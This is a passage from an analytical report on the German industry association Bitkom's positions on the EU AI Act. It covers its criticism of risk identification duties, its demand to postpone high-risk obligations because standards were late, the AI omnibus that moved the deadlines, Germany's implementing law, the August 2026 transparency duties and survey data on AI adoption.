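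Bitkom also welcomed the code's approach to safety, which focuses on results and lets providers choose their methods. It argued that this suits a fast-changing technology. On copyright, Bitkom was pleased that providers are, in its reading, generally not responsible for data sets that others have compiled. But it objected to new paperwork, such as the duty to document complaints from copyright holders. Keeping these records takes providers time, but without them the AI Office would find it hard to check whether a provider had dealt with a complaint.

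Its main criticism concerned "open-ended risk identification", which applies to the most powerful models. According to Bitkom, providers must continuously search for any conceivable risk a model could cause. Dehmel said the code defined risks to fundamental rights and society ambiguously, and that there were often hardly any established methods for finding and assessing them. In her view, this created new legal uncertainty for European providers. The duty also applies to companies based outside Europe, since the Act binds any provider that places a model on the EU market.

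The Act's definition of systemic risk is an argument for such a search. It refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. A provider could work through a fixed list of the dangers experts knew about in 2025, find nothing, and release a model with a new danger that a broader search would have revealed. The provider is also in the best position to look, because it can examine the model before anyone else uses it.

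Dehmel's objection is strongest on when a provider may stop looking for risks. The Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, a narrower category than the "conceivable" risks Bitkom describes. If the AI Office keeps to the Act's wording, a provider can defend a careful search that missed a risk no expert had expected. A provider expected to consider every conceivable risk could never complete its search. Wintergerst's 2023 argument that a provider cannot foresee everything others will build on its model also supports limiting the search to reasonably foreseeable risks.

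Bitkom's praise and its criticism partly conflict. A provider that chooses its own methods has no official method to point to when the AI Office asks whether its search was good enough. More detailed instructions would give providers more certainty but reduce the freedom that Bitkom welcomed.

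## Missing standards, the call for delay and the August 2026 deadline

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies needed harmonised standards more than guidelines to meet them. In spring 2025, Bitkom concluded that the standards would come too late. It set out its case in two papers, and Wintergerst adopted their main demand in September.

### The papers of May and June 2025

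In its May 2025 paper *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*, Bitkom said work on the standards was too slow and many drafts were too detailed. It also objected to "homegrown European standards" where international ones already existed, because companies that sell worldwide would have to follow two sets of rules.

Bitkom wanted the drafting committee to build on what companies already do. It cited ISO 9001, a general quality management standard for which 1.25 million sites worldwide hold certificates, and ISO 31000 on risk management. A manufacturer could then add the AI Act's requirements to its existing system instead of running a second one. But the committee would still have had to write some parts itself, because the international standards do not cover everything the Act requires. ISO 31000, for example, deals with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about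 harm to other people.

The Commission's revised request called for the standards to be available by August 2025. In its June paper, *AI Act Simplification*, Bitkom cited internal estimates from JTC 21, the committee drafting them, that the first might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026, four months after the duties were due to start. Companies would then need time to adapt. Bitkom expected about 35 standards to matter for high-risk systems and wrote that complying with just one often takes more than 12 months.

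Both papers therefore asked the EU to postpone the high-risk duties by at least 24 months, both for the sensitive uses in Annex III and for AI in regulated products. In June, Bitkom added that fines should also start 24 months later, and that the Commission should postpone the transparency duties because it was "entirely unclear" how companies could meet them. Bitkom sent members of the Bundestag a paper on simplifying the Act on 17 June, according to the Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2026).

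One of Bitkom's June proposals is hard to reconcile with its complaint about missing standards. Bitkom wanted to delete Article 41, which provides for common specifications, the Commission's substitute for late standards. It argued that the mere possibility of a substitute discourages companies from investing in standards. Yet it acknowledged in a footnote that proving compliance by other means can be more burdensome than using common specifications. A small company with no seat on the standards committee might well have preferred an imperfect text from the Commission to another two years of waiting.

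### Wintergerst's demand and the survey behind it

Wintergerst took up the demand when he presented Bitkom's annual AI survey on 15 September 2025. He said the EU must postpone the high-risk duties by at least two years, because missing standards and the resulting legal uncertainty otherwise threatened to cause "eine Innovationsvollbremsung" (an emergency stop for innovation) in high-risk AI. He also asked for more flexible rules for medical devices and machinery, which other EU laws already regulate heavily, and for a federal contact point to help companies use AI in line with the Act.

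In the survey, 56% of the 604 companies agreed that the Act creates more drawbacks than benefits for German companies. Bitkom also asked whether the Act affected them:

| How companies saw their own position, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Affected as a deployer | 23% |
| Affected as a provider | 1% |
| Still checking | 30% |
| Not affected | 32% |
| Had not yet looked at the Act | 11% |

Only the companies in the first two rows, about 145 of them, answered the question on effort. Of these, 49% expected a very high effort and 44% a rather high one, which add up to the 93% that Bitkom often cites. Even with a margin of error of about four percentage points, a large majority expected a lot of work. But only 1% called themselves providers, or about six companies, so the survey shows almost nothing about the group that has the heaviest high-risk duties and would gain most from standards.

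Some of the 145 may also have misjudged whether their systems were high-risk. About 70% thought they operated at least one high-risk system. Among all the companies using AI, however, 88% used it in customer contact and 57% in marketing, neither of which is usually high-risk, and only 14% used it in human resources. The 70% figure is possible, since AI in production or in a company's products can be high-risk, but it seems high. Such confusion would support Wintergerst's call for a contact point more than his call for a delay.

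Bitkom has not always made clear that the 93% refers only to companies affected by the Act. Its study report of February 2026 did so (Bitkom, 2026). A month later, *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, its written evidence to the Bundestag, gave the figure as the share of "companies", as if it covered all of them (Pawelczyk, 2026).

Asked what politicians should do for AI, 46% of the companies surveyed wanted the Act reformed, 51% wanted support for German AI providers, and 37% wanted no AI regulation for ten years, an idea under discussion in the United States. Bitkom did not report asking about postponing the high-risk duties, so the demand for a two-year delay is based on the timetable for the standards, not on the survey.

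### The case against a delay

A delay leaves people affected by high-risk systems without the Act's protection for longer. A woman whom a CV-ranking program puts at the bottom of the list because she took time off to raise children can still rely on equal treatment and data protection law. But those laws do not oblige the program's developer to test it for this fault before selling it, or to keep the technical file an authority would need to find the fault later. In its May paper, Bitkom justifies the extra time by the quality of the standards and does not discuss the longer gap in protection.

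A delay also affects companies that prepared early. A developer that hired specialists in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 has paid for work its competitors can now put off. The work is still useful, because the duties will still come and customers may ask for evidence before then. But companies have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline once one has been moved.

Another objection to delay is that industry is partly responsible for the late standards. Companies send experts to the committee, and if the EU moves the deadline whenever the standards are late, companies that want the duties to start later have little reason to hurry. Bitkom's June paper accepts part of this. It calls timely standards "a shared responsibility between industry and the Commission", although it blames the slow progress on the complexity of reaching consensus. The objection is strongest against large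 companies with experts on the committee and weak against small developers, which cannot affect the pace of the work and would have had to meet the duties without the standards.

The EU could have kept the date and postponed only the fines, as it had done for general-purpose models. Companies would still have had to start work on time, but they would have risked less if they misread the rules in good faith. This would have done little to help a developer whose customers refuse to buy a product without proof that it complies.

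### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, two months after Wintergerst's demand, according to Digital Policy Alert. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the night of 6–7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June.

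The new dates fall short of what Bitkom had asked for:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date under Bitkom's demand | Date under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 at the earliest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 at the earliest | 2 August 2028 |

Companies therefore gained 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. Reed Smith explains that the Act's high-risk regime no longer covers AI in machinery but still covers AI in toys, lifts and medical devices.

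The lawmakers largely agreed with Bitkom on the reasons for a delay. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that, according to the text, late standards, national supervisory structures and conformity assessment frameworks made compliance more burdensome than expected. Bitkom had complained about all of these. That does not prove that its lobbying caused the delay, since the standards were late regardless of its complaints.

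The omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies could stop preparing for August if they had trusted the political deal since May, but more cautious ones had to keep preparing for duties that, in the end, did not apply.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are complete. In May 2026, the lawmakers still described the standards as delayed. If JTC 21's 2025 estimate holds, companies will have the full set at most about a year before the first deadline, and the Commission must still check and cite each standard. Bitkom estimates that a year is often too short to adapt to a single standard. The delay has reduced the problem Wintergerst described, but companies could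 face it again in 2027.

In a statement from Bitkom (2026) on the day of the deal, Susanne Dehmel called it "a good signal" for industrial AI, because machinery makers would avoid duplicate testing and paperwork, and said the "urgently needed" postponement gave companies more legal certainty. But she wanted the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment. The deal also gave deployers of generative AI no extra time to meet the transparency duties, which she said they needed because the guidance they depended on would appear only shortly before the duties applied.

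### The German law

Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. The federal cabinet approved a draft implementing law, the KI-MIG, more than six months later, on 11 February 2026. Wintergerst had been asking for such a law since May 2024.

His response that day, in Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), was cautiously favourable. The draft made the Bundesnetzagentur the central authority among several, which he called "a pragmatic approach" given how many federal, state and sectoral bodies Germany already has. He doubted that a little over 60 additional staff could do the work unless the authorities used AI extensively. For the sandboxes, he wanted companies to get a reliable answer within 30 days.

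Wintergerst also warned that the bodies that test high-risk systems must not become a bottleneck, which he said had happened under the EU's medical device rules. He said companies must have such systems tested independently "in many cases". The Act requires this for AI in products such as medical devices, but not for recruitment software or most other systems in Annex III.

By March, Bitkom's main worry was the division of powers inside Germany. Under the draft, authorities in each of the 16 states supervise the AI that the state's public bodies use. Pawelczyk told the Bundestag that this could produce 16 regimes with different interpretations, and asked for binding coordination and a lead authority where several authorities have powers over the same company. Dehmel repeated the warning on 11 June, the day of the Bundestag's vote. In a statement from Bitkom (2026), she welcomed the law for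 settling responsibilities, but said the test would be whether the states applied it uniformly. The law went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, in July.

The risk of "16 different interpretations" applies to companies that sell to state bodies. A company that sells CV-ranking software only to private employers does not have to deal with 16 state authorities. If it also sells to state ministries or universities, it could meet different readings of the same requirement in Bavaria and Berlin. The law addressed Bitkom's oldest complaint, that companies had no authority to turn to, about a year after the EU's deadline but well before the postponed high-risk duties take effect.

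### The transparency duties of August 2026

With the high-risk duties postponed, the main new obligations on 2 August 2026 were those on transparency.

| Duty | Who must meet it |
|---|---|
| Design chatbots and similar systems so that users know they are dealing with AI | Provider |
| Mark AI-generated or altered content in a form that machines can read | Provider |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer |
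| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployer |
| Tell people when a system recognises their emotions or sorts them by biometric features | Deployer |

The last duty applies, for instance, to a call centre that uses software to detect anger in its customers' voices. The Act allows this, but the call centre must now tell the callers.

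On 31 July, two days before the duties took effect, Wintergerst said that too many questions were still open for companies to apply the new rules with legal certainty. He said the two-year transition had given them "in effect no time" to prepare because key guidelines and aids to interpretation had appeared only recently. He welcomed the postponement for high-risk AI and the relief for machinery. He expected the authorities to offer practical help, enforce the rules proportionately and coordinate their approach across Europe.

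The dates largely support him on the guidance. The Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May, the day after Dehmel's complaint. The voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling followed on 10 June (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)), 53 days before the duties applied. Companies could not rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the Commission and the AI Board approved it. They had done so by 20 July, when the final guidelines came out with 13 days left (European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026)).

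Companies also had less protection from mistakes under the transparency duties. Bitkom pointed out that authorities could impose fines from the first day these duties applied. Fines under the bans and the general-purpose model duties came only later.

"No time" is nevertheless an exaggeration. The wording of the duties had been public since July 2024, and a company doesn't need guidelines to tell users that they are chatting with an AI. The draft guidelines gave companies almost three months' notice of the Commission's thinking. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, technically the hardest of the duties.

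His complaint is most justified in borderline cases. A publisher that uses AI to correct spelling, shorten paragraphs and draft a few sentences needs to know which of these uses count as editing and which count as generation. The final guidelines address this question and treat spelling and grammar correction as standard editing. A publisher that waited for them had less than two weeks to change its procedures. Deployers like this one had no extension, which is why Dehmel had asked for one in May.

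The marking deadline for older systems passed on 2 December. Bitkom is not known to have commented on it.

### AI use in German companies

Bitkom's surveys show rapid growth in AI use among German companies, which may suggest that the Act is not holding back AI in Germany. The share of companies with at least 20 employees that use AI rose from 9% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 20% in 2024 (Bitkom (2024)), then to 36% in 2025. In September 2026 it reached 57% (Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026)).

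The exact share of companies using AI is uncertain. A Bundesnetzagentur (2025) survey of 808 companies in late 2024 found that about 30% used AI, one and a half times the share in Bitkom's survey that year. The Bundesnetzagentur sample included very small companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Such differences cannot explain the rise across Bitkom's own surveys, which is too steep.

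Companies' opinion of the Act worsened as they used more AI. In the 2026 survey of 603 companies, two thirds saw more drawbacks than benefits in it, up from 56% a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026). Legal problems were also a common obstacle to using AI, though not the most common. Schäfer reports in *Bitkom-Umfrage* that 85% of companies not using AI said they lacked technical know-how, while 66% cited legal hurdles and uncertainty. Among companies using AI, 66% cited data protection and 56% legal uncertainty. Neither legal figure separates the AI Act from other laws.

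The growth does not disprove Wintergerst's prediction of an emergency braking of innovation. He was talking about the high-risk duties, which did not apply in any of these years, and he predicted the braking only if the EU kept to its timetable, which it changed. The figures also do not measure how many more companies would have adopted AI without the Act.

They also measure the use of AI, while Wintergerst's claim concerns its development. A company that subscribes to a chatbot counts as an AI user just as one that builds diagnostic software does, and AI use in Germany could keep growing even if every developer of high-risk systems moved abroad. The share of AI-using companies that put AI into their own products or services, which rose from 12% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, comes closer to what he meant, but it includes companies that only add someone else's model to a product. Testing his claim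 would require counting the high-risk systems that companies develop, abandon or launch outside the EU before and after December 2027.
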